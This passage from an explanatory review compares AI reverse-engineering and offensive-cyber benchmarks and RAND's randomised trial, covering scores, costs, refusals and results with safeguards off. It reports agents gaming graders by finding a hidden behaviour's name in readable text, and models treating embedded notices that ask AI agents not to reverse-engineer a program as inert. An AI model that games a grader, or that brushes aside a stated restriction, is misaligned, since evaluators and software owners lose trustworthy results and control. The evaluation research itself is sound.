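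The same uncertainty affects the total expert time. With a limit of two hours per challenge, the 48 challenges took at most 96 hours of work if one expert handled each, or 288 if all three worked on every one. The developers report the limit but not how long the experts took, so the baseline includes a score for quality but no measure of speed. For the models, they report token counts but not time or dollar cost.

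As a rough comparison, two hours of one expert's time would cost $120 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour. In CrackMeBench, a later benchmark, a run by the newer GPT-5.5 used 606,161 tokens, almost exactly CREBench's limit, and cost an estimated $3.39. Three such attempts would cost about $10. The model would be much cheaper per challenge, but it would leave most of the hard challenges unsolved. The experts may also have finished many of theirs in far less than two hours, which would narrow the cost gap.

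### CrackMeBench has no human baseline

*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026), published a month after CREBench, tested agents on similar puzzles but had no human participants. The agents had to find a password, a file or a serial-number generator that a small program would accept. The main score covers 12 programs that the researchers generated. Another eight came from a public website where solutions may be available, so the researchers used them only for calibration.

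| Model | Generated programs solved | Public programs solved | Average time, generated | Average cost, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 12 | 3 of 8 | 109 seconds | $0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 208 seconds | $0.54 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 8 | 207 seconds | $0.14 |

CrackMeBench reports the times and costs that CREBench lacks, but it has no human baseline to compare them with. The costs are estimates from public prices and include failed runs. Dividing each model's total cost by the number of programs it solved gives about $0.94 per solved program for GPT-5.5, $0.93 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.34 for Kimi K2. Kimi K2 also solved the fewest programs.

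Each agent had five minutes, which David and Gervais say they did not intend to approximate an expert's session on the hardest public programs. The limit probably lowered the scores, since every failed run ended without a submitted answer and several successes came in the last minute. The generated programs also have only 17 to 54 lines of source code, while those in Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) average about 16,900.

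Both benchmarks report pass@3 but define it differently. CREBench takes the best of three separate attempts, while CrackMeBench lets the agent submit up to three answers during one five-minute run. No agent in CrackMeBench submitted a second answer, so its pass@3 scores are identical to its single-answer scores and are more comparable to the experts' single attempt in CREBench.

Some evaluators estimate human time when they have no full panel. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long an expert would need for each task in one of its sets of cyber tests, some of which require reverse engineering. It can then describe a model by the length of the tasks it completes. AISI calls such measures inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. In CREBench, which has examples of both, GPT-5.4 scored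 100 on programs using the well-known RC4 cipher and 25 on those using the obscure SC2000.

### Whether the human advantage has lasted

CREBench's results stop at a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, and several stronger models have come out since. The October study by Doria and colleagues gives some reason to think the experts' lead has shrunk, since GPT-5.5 Pro, a successor to GPT-5.4, was among the agents that passed its test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model tested in both studies, did poorly in each, and completed all four sub-tasks on 8.8% of CREBench's challenges.

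The October result does not overturn CREBench's, because the October tasks were more favourable to the agents. Doria and colleagues gave points for written statements about programs with undisguised ciphers, while CREBench required working code and a correct hidden input. GPT-5.5's performance in CrackMeBench is more relevant. One of the generated programs keeps the data for its password check encrypted until it runs, which resembles CREBench's hardest level, and GPT-5.5 solved it in 91 seconds. However, that program has only 42 lines of code, and there is no human time to compare with the model's.

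Safeguards may make it harder to bring the comparison up to date. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in only nine of its 1,041 attempts at CREBench, too few to affect its score much. But by July 2026, *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break ciphers, could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the tests. It could include Claude Mythos 5, which scored highest, only through a collaboration with researchers at Anthropic. If outside evaluators repeated CREBench on a current public model, a low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill.

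## SRE-Bench and the cost of protected binaries

CREBench and CrackMeBench used small programs, and much of CREBench's cipher code resembles code that models could have seen in training. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a benchmark built to avoid both problems. It was released in August 2026 and consists of 19 programs that specialists wrote from scratch and kept private. The programs average about 16,900 lines of source code, compared with 526 in CREBench. Nearly half of the test binaries are also protected by extra layers that hide the program's code and resist analysis.

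The scores depend heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the binaries under public conditions and 55.8% in an internal test without safeguards.

### Nineteen programs, 262 binaries

| Domain | Programs | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 4 | Write a client that can talk to a server in an undocumented, encrypted protocol |
| File format | 4 | Write a decoder for a private archive format, given only the program that creates the archives |
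| Game | 4 | Trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in ordinary play |
| Malware | 4 | Write a tool that undoes an infection and keeps the user's data |
| Firmware | 3 | Gain increasing control of a fictional locked microcontroller |

Spence and colleagues compiled each of the 16 non-firmware programs in eight ordinary ways, varying whether the code was optimised, whether the original names were kept, and whether library code was inside the file or loaded separately. They then made eight protected versions of each program. The three firmware programs have two versions each, so the total is 16 × 16 + 3 × 2 = 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks, giving 1,572 tasks.

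The agents had a decompiler, a debugger and other standard tools, and could run the programs, unlike the agents in Doria and colleagues' study. All scoring follows fixed rules. In the game domain, for example, a checker replays the agent's moves and records which hidden behaviours they trigger. The developers also had agents look for ways to score without doing the work. In an early build, one agent found a hidden behaviour by searching the binary for readable text, which still included the behaviour's internal name. The developers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks. They left out exploit development to measure reverse engineering separately.

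The 262 binaries are far from independent. The game behaves identically in all four programming languages, and the protocol and firmware programs are also versions of a single design. A model that handles one version will probably do well on the others, so the results are better evidence about a handful of designs than about software in general. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that 19 programs is few and that the largest commercial systems run to millions of lines of code.

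### Why recognising a program spoils the test

Even a vague memory of a program can distort the result of a reverse-engineering test, because the task is to work out what an unknown program does. In many other security tests, contamination matters only if the model has seen something specific, such as the exact flaw it has to find. If an agent recognises a binary as a modified copy of gzip, a compression program whose source code is public, it can immediately identify the program's purpose, main parts and likely algorithm. The analysts Votipka and colleagues interviewed needed an overview and a good deal of scanning to get that far. The agent only has to find what changed, so its score partly measures memory.

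Spence and colleagues used three compression programs to test the effects of familiarity and size. They compiled each program in the same eight ways, all without protection. The first was a new program of about 1,100 lines, the second was a version of gzip with about 200 changed lines, and the third was SRE-Bench's own compressor, which is both new and large.

| Program | Model | Fully solved | Cost per binary | Minutes per binary |
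|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, new | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 |
| Small, new | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 |
| SRE-Bench compressor | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 |
| SRE-Bench compressor | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 |

An evaluator who used either of the easier programs would have concluded that the two models were equally good. The small program also shows that novelty alone does not make a task hard.

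The evidence that memory made the modified gzip easy is weaker. SRE-Bench's compressor combines six altered compression methods with error correction, so an agent has more to work out than with gzip. The experiment included no unpublished program as small and simple as gzip, so it cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of a simpler design.

SRE-Bench's developers do not release the binaries, so that the benchmark stays out of future training data. Instead, they run it themselves for researchers who ask. They also checked their paper for leaks by confirming that a small model could use the binaries to recover every program detail in the paper within 200 requests. Because the binaries are private, outsiders cannot inspect the tasks for mistakes.

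### Scores with safeguards on

For the public setting, Spence and colleagues tested eight models with their safeguards on. Each ran at its highest reasoning effort in the same simple agent software, with limits of 500 steps and six hours per binary.

| Model | Runs graded | Solved, share of graded runs | Solved, share of all 262 | Average cost | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 56.9% | $13.50 | 18 |
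| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 30.5% | $42.50 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | 22.9% | $34.70 | 123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | 12.2% | $23.60 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | 3.8% | $17.80 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.8% | 0.8% | $0.50 | 61 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.9% | 0.8% | $13.50 | 66 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $26.60 | 149 |

A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six tasks. The published percentages leave out runs that produced nothing to grade because the model refused or ran out of context. Counting those runs as failures hardly changes GPT-5.6 Sol's result, since only eight are missing. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's later model, has 81 missing, and its solve rate falls from 82.3% to 56.9%. The lower rate is closer to what a customer would have experienced, although the higher one better reflects what the model could do when it did not refuse.

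Astra's missing runs include all 64 games and all six firmware binaries, but it produced gradable results on at least 53 of the 64 malware binaries. Spence and colleagues say the refusals raise concerns about how useful the public version is for reverse engineering.

Missing runs also distort the domain averages. GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on five firmware binaries and had no gradable result on the sixth. Spence and colleagues report its firmware average as 6.00 out of 6, while Vals AI, which counts the missing run as zero, reports 5.00. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19 on malware, but its published averages imply that only about 27 of its 64 malware runs were gradable.

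### The same benchmark without restrictions

The internal tests used OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent software, Codex and Claude Code, with safeguards off and no budget cap. Staff from both companies co-wrote the paper. Each model made four attempts at every binary at maximum reasoning effort.

| Model | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
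| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

The results include Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card Anthropic published in September 2026, after the benchmark's release. Spence and colleagues report no results for Google models.

OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same two figures for Astra and puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.9% on one attempt. One extra success in Sol's 1,048 attempts would account for the 0.1-point difference. The announcement also lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, the same as its score in the public setting, so it probably compares unrestricted results for OpenAI's models with a restricted result for Anthropic's. Astra would still have a large lead over Opus 5 if both scores came from the public setting.

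With all 262 binaries as the denominator, GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate rises from 30.5% in the public setting to 55.8% per attempt in the internal one. Astra's public score of 82.3% excludes games, its weakest domain internally, and covers only protocol, file-format and malware binaries. On those three domains, Astra succeeded in 723 of 768 internal attempts, or 94.1%. That makes the gap between the settings about 12 points, twice the 5.7 points between the headline figures.

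Several conditions changed together, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each. The step and time limits were probably not the main cause for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its public runs averaged 196 steps and 88 minutes, well within both. Tighter limits can matter a lot, though. On a different benchmark, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score of 5.5% to a 300-turn limit, and reports 11.5% for similar runs that hit fewer limits.

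In the internal tests, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the share of binaries it solved per attempt almost tenfold, from 5.8% to 55.8%, while it generated about eight times as much text. Identifying an SRE-Bench result therefore requires the effort level as well as the model's name. Astra solved 72.2% at medium effort, with about a seventh of the output Sol generated for its best score.

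### Cleaning up after malware

In the malware domain, the agent receives a harmless imitation of malware, called an implant. When activated in an isolated system, the implant simulates six common kinds of malicious behaviour, such as holding files to ransom or contacting a control server. The agent has to understand the implant well enough to write a cleanup tool. For each behaviour, the agent earns a point if the tool removes the malicious changes, stops the behaviour from returning and leaves the user's data intact. A tool that alters anything that was there before the infection scores zero overall, so the agent cannot succeed by deleting everything.

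This scoring penalises wrong conclusions, whereas the understanding score in Basque and colleagues' trial mostly did not. An agent that mistakes one of the user's files for part of the malware can lose every point.

The next table shows how often the models fully solved binaries in each domain. For the internal tests, the figures are averages per attempt.

| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol, public | GPT-5.6 Sol, internal | Mythos 5.1, internal | Opus 5.5, internal | GPT-6 Astra, internal |
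|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 65.6% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| File format | 43.8% | 93.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Game | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| Malware | 7.8% | 20.3% | 8.2% | 83.6% | 88.3% |
| Firmware (six binaries) | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Mythos 5.1's overall rate of 53.9% is a poor guide to its performance in any one domain, because it solved nearly every protocol and file-format binary and almost none of the games or malware. A security company choosing a model for malware analysis would learn much more from its malware results than from the overall score.

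Some malware failures came from unclear instructions. Anthropic's models took the internal test twice, the second time with an added sentence explaining how the grader judged the cleanup. Opus 5.5's overall solve rate rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. If the whole gain came from malware, its malware solve rate rose from about 60% to 84%. Mythos 5.1 gained less than one percentage point overall, so misunderstanding the grading cannot explain most of its failures. The main results for Anthropic's models use the clearer prompt. Spence and colleagues do not report the same comparison for OpenAI's models, so Opus 5.5 and Astra may have had different instructions.

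### What protection does to scores

Software companies protect binaries to guard trade secrets and prevent copying, and malware authors do so to delay analysts. SRE-Bench's protection suite has 44 techniques, more than half of which have no public implementation, according to its developers. It encrypts a program in small pieces, and some versions decrypt each piece only when the program needs it, so a copy of the computer's memory contains only fragments. Other versions fetch the decryption key from a licence server every time the program starts. The developers designed the protection to make analysis require more resources, and they do not claim it is unbreakable.

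Removing names from unprotected binaries also lowered most models' scores. The four weakest public models lost between 50% and 71% of their points. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%, and Astra lost nothing. The weaker models evidently relied on names to find their way through a program.

Protection had a larger effect on most models. With the other build settings held constant, GPT-5.6 Sol's average in the public test fell from 4.69 points out of 6 to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra lost only 0.10 points. Sol's losses varied by domain. Based on the per-binary scores that Vals AI publishes, its average fell from 4.0 to 0.5 on malware but only from 3.8 to 3.2 on games. The contrast is large, although each unprotected average covers just four binaries.

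Protection looks much less effective in the internal tests.

| Model and setting | Unprotected binaries solved | Protected binaries solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal | 63% | 47% |
| Mythos 5.1, internal | 54% | 52% |
| Opus 5.5, internal | 85% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, internal | 89% | 87% |

OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards. If that holds for version 5.1, protecting the binaries cut the model's score to almost nothing in the public test but barely changed it in the internal one. The public result therefore does not show that protected binaries are beyond the model's ability. A developer who relied on it to judge whether protection would keep a program's workings secret would be far too optimistic.

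The suite's developers also tried embedding polite notices asking AI agents not to reverse-engineer the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the notices as inert in a single reasoning step. In one version, a notice helped locate the protected code. The developers report this as a failed idea and leave the notices off by default.

### What protection does to costs

Spence and colleagues calculate cost per point by dividing everything spent on a group of binaries, including failed runs, by the points earned. The figures come from the public test.

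| Model | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected | Increase | Points on protected binaries, out of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.15 | $3.18 | 1.5 times | 504 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.52 | $22.39 | 3.4 times | 303 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7.22 | $66.98 | 9.3 times | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | $11.02 | $138.54 | 12.6 times | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $6.93 | $105.79 | 15.3 times | 35 |
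| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.34 | $6.77 | 19.7 times | 10 |
| Grok 4.5 | $18.56 | $654.31 | 35.3 times | 2 |

GLM-5.2 earned no points on protected binaries, at a cost of about $3,040.

For Astra, protection added about a dollar per point, or $6 for a binary with all six tasks solved. That would hardly deter anyone seriously interested in the program. The 35-fold increase for Grok 4.5 is much less certain because it is based on two points. A third point for the same money would have reduced it to about 24-fold.

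These ratios also don't isolate the effect of protection. All the protected binaries lack names and have optimised code, while the unprotected group includes easier versions that keep their names. Weak models lose many points when names are missing, so part of their increase in cost comes from that difference.

A low cost per point does not necessarily make a model good value. On protected binaries, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost less than a third as much per point as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored only 10 of 768 possible points. Isolated successes on other programs do not help someone who needs a particular program analysed. Spending more on a hard binary did not reliably help either. Vals AI found that Sol's most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that it never fully solved.

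### Choosing among four answers

Astra scored 99.2% because at least one of its four attempts was correct on 260 of the 262 binaries. The benchmark's private grader identified the correct attempts afterwards. An analyst with an unknown binary has no such grader and may have four conflicting answers.

| Correct attempts out of four | Binaries |
|---|---|
| 4 | 191 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 13 |
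| 0 | 2 |

All four attempts were correct on 191 binaries. On the 69 binaries with both correct and incorrect attempts, an analyst who picked an attempt at random would have been right 57% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, picking at random gives 88.0% accuracy, the same as making one attempt. Making four attempts therefore costs about four times as much without improving the final answer, unless someone can tell which attempt is correct.

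Some tasks let an agent check its own work. In the file-format domain, the agent has the program that creates archives, so it can compress a file and see whether its decoder restores it. The game gives no sign when a player triggers a hidden behaviour, and both binaries that Astra never solved were games. With malware, choosing the wrong cleanup tool could destroy the data the tool was supposed to save. Spence and colleagues did not test whether a model can pick its own best answer, and they leave the question open.

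### No human times

Spence and colleagues report no human attempts at SRE-Bench and no solving times. The 5,000 expert hours they mention went into building the benchmark, or about 260 hours per program, including work on the graders and the protection suite. An outsider might need much more or much less time to analyse a finished program. Each program has a reference solution that earns full marks, which shows that the tasks can be solved, but the people who wrote these solutions had access to the design.

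The lack of a baseline also affects the paper's comparison between agents and people. Spence and colleagues say that optimisation and linking are the main obstacles for human analysts but barely affect the strongest models. That may be right, but the claim about human analysts relies on general knowledge of how they work, since nobody measured how much those settings slow people down on these binaries.

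As a rough comparison, Astra's average of $13.50 per binary in the public test would pay for less than 14 minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour. Apvrille and Nakov estimate that fully understanding one malware sample takes one to ten days, so an expert would almost certainly need more than 14 minutes for a program of 16,900 lines. The agent is therefore very likely cheaper on the binaries it solves, not counting the time an analyst would need to confirm its solutions.

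## RAND's randomised trial on offensive tasks

Unlike SRE-Bench, a trial run by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, had human participants and included exploit development. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole practice attack.

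RAND published that result in May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had solved all of the same challenges, each in under an hour and with little human help.

### Who took part and what they attempted

The trial had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI, and the other half formed control groups without it. RAND reported results separately for each skill tier, including novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the challenges.

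RAND randomly chose which half of its participants got the AI, so the two halves should have had similar skill and motivation on average. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a comparison without random assignment, in which the security training company Hack The Box compared 120 competition teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. RAND's estimates suggest the opposite, with novices gaining more. However, the beginners who chose to compete with agents in the Hack The Box comparison may have been weaker to start with.

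People in the control group of a randomised trial can still open a chatbot on their phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this kind of unsanctioned use as a threat specific to AI trials. Suppose AI raises the completion rate from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's rate then rises to 25%, and the trial measures a gain of 15 points instead of 20.

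Each of the three exercises was an attack chain, a series of steps that make up a complete attack. They covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. RAND does not mention reverse engineering in its summary, and none of the estimates there is for reverse engineering alone. Finding a vulnerability does not always require reverse engineering, since the source code may be available or the flaw may lie in how a system was configured.

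### Small groups and uncertain gains

| Group | Gain in completion with AI, easiest exercise | Speed of those who finished, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 18 percentage points | 2.2 times faster |
| Technical participants | 5 percentage points | 1.4 times faster |

The speed differences were not statistically significant, and in general neither were the completion gains. A real effect of 18 points would matter a great deal, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect it. Suppose there were four groups of 39 people each, and novices completed the exercise 20% of the time without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +38 points, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

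Under the same assumptions, a trial would need nearly 100 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The stricter threshold would require about 170 novices per group.

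Aguirre and colleagues say the larger estimates for novices may reflect skill-levelling, in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers by helping the weaker ones more. Novices also gained more in the Arizona State and EURECOM reverse-engineering trial. But RAND's evidence that the tiers differ is even weaker than its evidence that novices gained, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of both tiers' estimates. If technical participants in the illustration went from 60% to 65%, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 29 points.

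The technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If 90% of them could finish the easiest exercise unaided, even perfect help would have raised the completion rate by only 10 percentage points. The completion rate could then rise only slightly even if the help greatly reduced the effort required.

### When almost nobody finishes

Nearly everyone failed the more difficult exercises, with or without AI. Researchers call this a floor effect. When both groups score close to zero, the measure cannot detect help that does not lead to full success.

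A long chain of steps makes floor effects likely. If an exercise has five steps and participants have a 50% chance of passing each one, about 3% will complete them all. If AI raises the chance of passing only the first step to 90%, the share who finish rises to just 5.6%. In groups of 39, that is roughly one person without AI and two with it. The difference would almost certainly not be statistically significant, even though AI had nearly doubled the share of people who passed the first step.

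A floor result still puts an upper limit on the likely completion rate. If none of 78 people with AI had completed an exercise, the true completion rate for such people would probably be below 4%. RAND's results are therefore good evidence that chatbots from 2025 did not make the harder attacks easy for most participants.

The same problem arose in a biology trial of similar size. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial of 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks that together model a way of producing a virus from genetic material. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (p = 0.759). These rates are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76. However, a separate analysis of intermediate steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on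 the task, that AI helped people progress.

RAND divided its attack chains into questions, and novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live hacking competition, points to a similar benefit. It reports that some participants with little or no experience used AI to learn concepts they lacked and then solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached.

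The pattern could also be a selection effect. Everyone attempts the opening questions, but only those who pass them reach the later ones. If AI helps some weaker novices pass the opening questions, the AI group will contain more weak novices at the next stage, and its success rate there may fall even if AI helps every one of them. A smaller gain on later questions is therefore not clear evidence that AI is worse at helping with them.

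*Script Kiddie Uplift* counts how many steps people complete instead of using an all-or-nothing score. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools.) In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices got nearly one step further on average when they had code from an AI model. A step count can detect help that a completion rate misses, but one extra step matters much more if it is the one where attacks usually fail. RAND therefore recommends that future measurements focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

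### Comparing only those who finished

The speedups of 2.2 and 1.4 times describe only people who completed a challenge. RAND assigned participants at random, but AI can change who finishes, so the finishers in the two groups may differ in skill as well as in access to AI.

This can hide a real gain in speed. Suppose five novices would need 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 hours to finish a challenge unaided, and AI would halve each person's time.

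| | Finish within 8 hours | Average time of finishers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 of 5 | 5 hours |
| With AI | 5 of 5 | 3.5 hours |

AI made everyone twice as fast, but comparing the average times of people who finished makes the gain look like only 1.4 times. The two slowest people ran out of time without AI, so their times count only in the average with AI.

The error can also make AI look helpful when it does harm. Suppose three people would finish unaided in 2, 4 and 6 hours, an average of 4. With AI, the fastest still takes 2 hours, but the two slower ones follow bad advice and never finish. The average among those who finish falls to 2 hours, so AI appears to have doubled their speed, although its only effect was to stop two people from finishing.

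RAND's novices completed the easiest exercise more often with AI, so the finishers' times are more likely to understate the benefit. This is only a guess, because both the completion gain and the speed gain could be due to chance. Comparing the share of each full group that had finished by a given hour would keep the randomised groups intact, because it would include people who never finished.

### How often the models refused

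Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse at least one request. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or a fifth of everyone with AI access) needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

The models could have refused only a small share of requests and still have refused half of the participants at least once. If each person made 50 requests and the models refused 1.4% of them at random, about half of the participants would encounter a refusal. Real refusals are probably more concentrated, because people keep retrying the request that the model turned down.

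Refusals seem to have mattered less in some other studies. Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI data company Scale, reports on a biology study in which refusals did not meaningfully limit novices' access to most of the relevant information. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, models seldom refused the kind of requests in the benchmark, even when they recognised the safety concerns in a separate test. Refusal rates depend on the subject, the wording and the model, so RAND's figure applies to its participants using these models in late 2025.

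The refusals also affect how well the completion results measure danger. RAND measured the help people got from commercial models with their safeguards on. An attacker with an unrestricted model might gain more, but the comparison with a group that had no AI cannot show how much more. A small measured gain could mean that the models lacked skill, that they refused to use it, or that people didn't know how to use the help they got.

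### The retest with Claude Code

Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the chatbots in the trial, Claude Code can run commands itself. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totalled less than $20.

The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. People occasionally stepped in, but only when a process had stopped responding. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, including some that technically skilled people had failed to solve with eight hours and a chatbot.

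If that is right, the uplift on the harder exercises went from almost nothing to almost 100 percentage points, because nearly everyone without AI had failed them. The conclusion is plausible, but RAND did not test it by giving Claude Code to a new group of novices and comparing them with a control group. The researchers knew that the challenges were solvable and could tell a stuck process from a slow one, whereas a novice might give up or never get the software running. The summary states that the models could solve each challenge but gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

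Both the models and the way people used them had changed between the trial and the retest, so the retest does not show whether GPT-5 would have solved the challenges in August 2025 if RAND had let it run commands. An evaluator who tests only chatbots could therefore underestimate what attackers can do with the same models.

In at least one run, a model also benefited from traces that a different model had left on the target. RAND presents this as a security finding, since an agent might exploit a system more cheaply if its owner has not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. The leftover traces also mean that not every run started from the same point, and that run's time and cost understate what a fresh attempt would have needed.

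Other evidence makes the overall result more plausible. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* compares human teams with 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models. The challenges were newly written for a live event, so the agents could not have memorised published solutions. The advanced agents beat most of the human teams in about a fifth of the cumulative running time.

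Larger targets were still difficult for the models in the retest. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, agents attacked a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps, and the best single run reached 22. Scores kept rising as AISI let the models use more computing power, so these figures depend on the limit it set.

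### What tests of attack leave out

RAND's challenges had no defenders watching for intruders, closing accounts or disconnecting machines. An agent that noisily tries one thing after another can succeed on such a target, whereas a security team might notice it within minutes. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders, because agents are close to solving all the tests that lack them. They acknowledge that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

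Sperisen and colleagues also point out that AI may be helping defenders, and that a test of attack alone does not measure this. A system's owner can use an agent to look for the same flaws an attacker would, and may be able to fix them before any attack. If so, a large rise in what novices can do to an unpatched test machine would lead to a smaller rise in successful attacks on real ones.

The two effects need not cancel out. An attacker needs one flaw that still works, while a defender has to find the flaws, write or obtain the fixes and install them on every affected machine. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. The original trial report had already advised companies to keep fixing known vulnerabilities and to prepare for more persistent attackers. In December 2026, the UK's National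 Cyber Security Centre went further, stating in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

### How quickly the trial went out of date

The newest models in the trial dated from August 2025 and were more than nine months old when RAND published the results on May 28, 2026. The retest reflects AI capabilities as of April. Publicly available agents had therefore made the trial's main finding out of date before RAND published it.

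In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need, was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. The trial was published nine and a half months after the release of the newest models it tested. Over that period, task length would slightly more than double at the older rate and quadruple at the newer one.

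Models soon beat the harder tests too. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges, including the 32-step one that Opus 4.6 had failed to complete. AISI then built a more difficult range. On December 2, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten it.

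Human trials cannot easily keep up with new models, because recruiting people, running the sessions and analysing the results takes months. Researchers also have to keep the models fixed during the trial, or late starters will get different help from early ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. RAND's trial is therefore evidence about people below expert level using 2025 chatbots with safeguards on, working for up to eight hours on undefended targets.

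The control group's results should go out of date more slowly, since they do not depend on any model. RAND could compare new agents with that group without recruiting anyone else, much as Doria and colleagues reused the record of an earlier trial. But even an unaided baseline can shift, because someone who has spent a year learning from chatbots may perform better even when working without one. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described changes in users' abilities as well as in the models.

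Researchers can also reuse the transcripts from a trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reexamined those from the 2025 biology trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. This gives a reason to doubt that the 2025 result still holds, but it does not provide a new estimate of uplift, because better advice would not necessarily have enabled the novices to finish the laboratory work.

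## Whether reverse-engineering results carry over to exploit development

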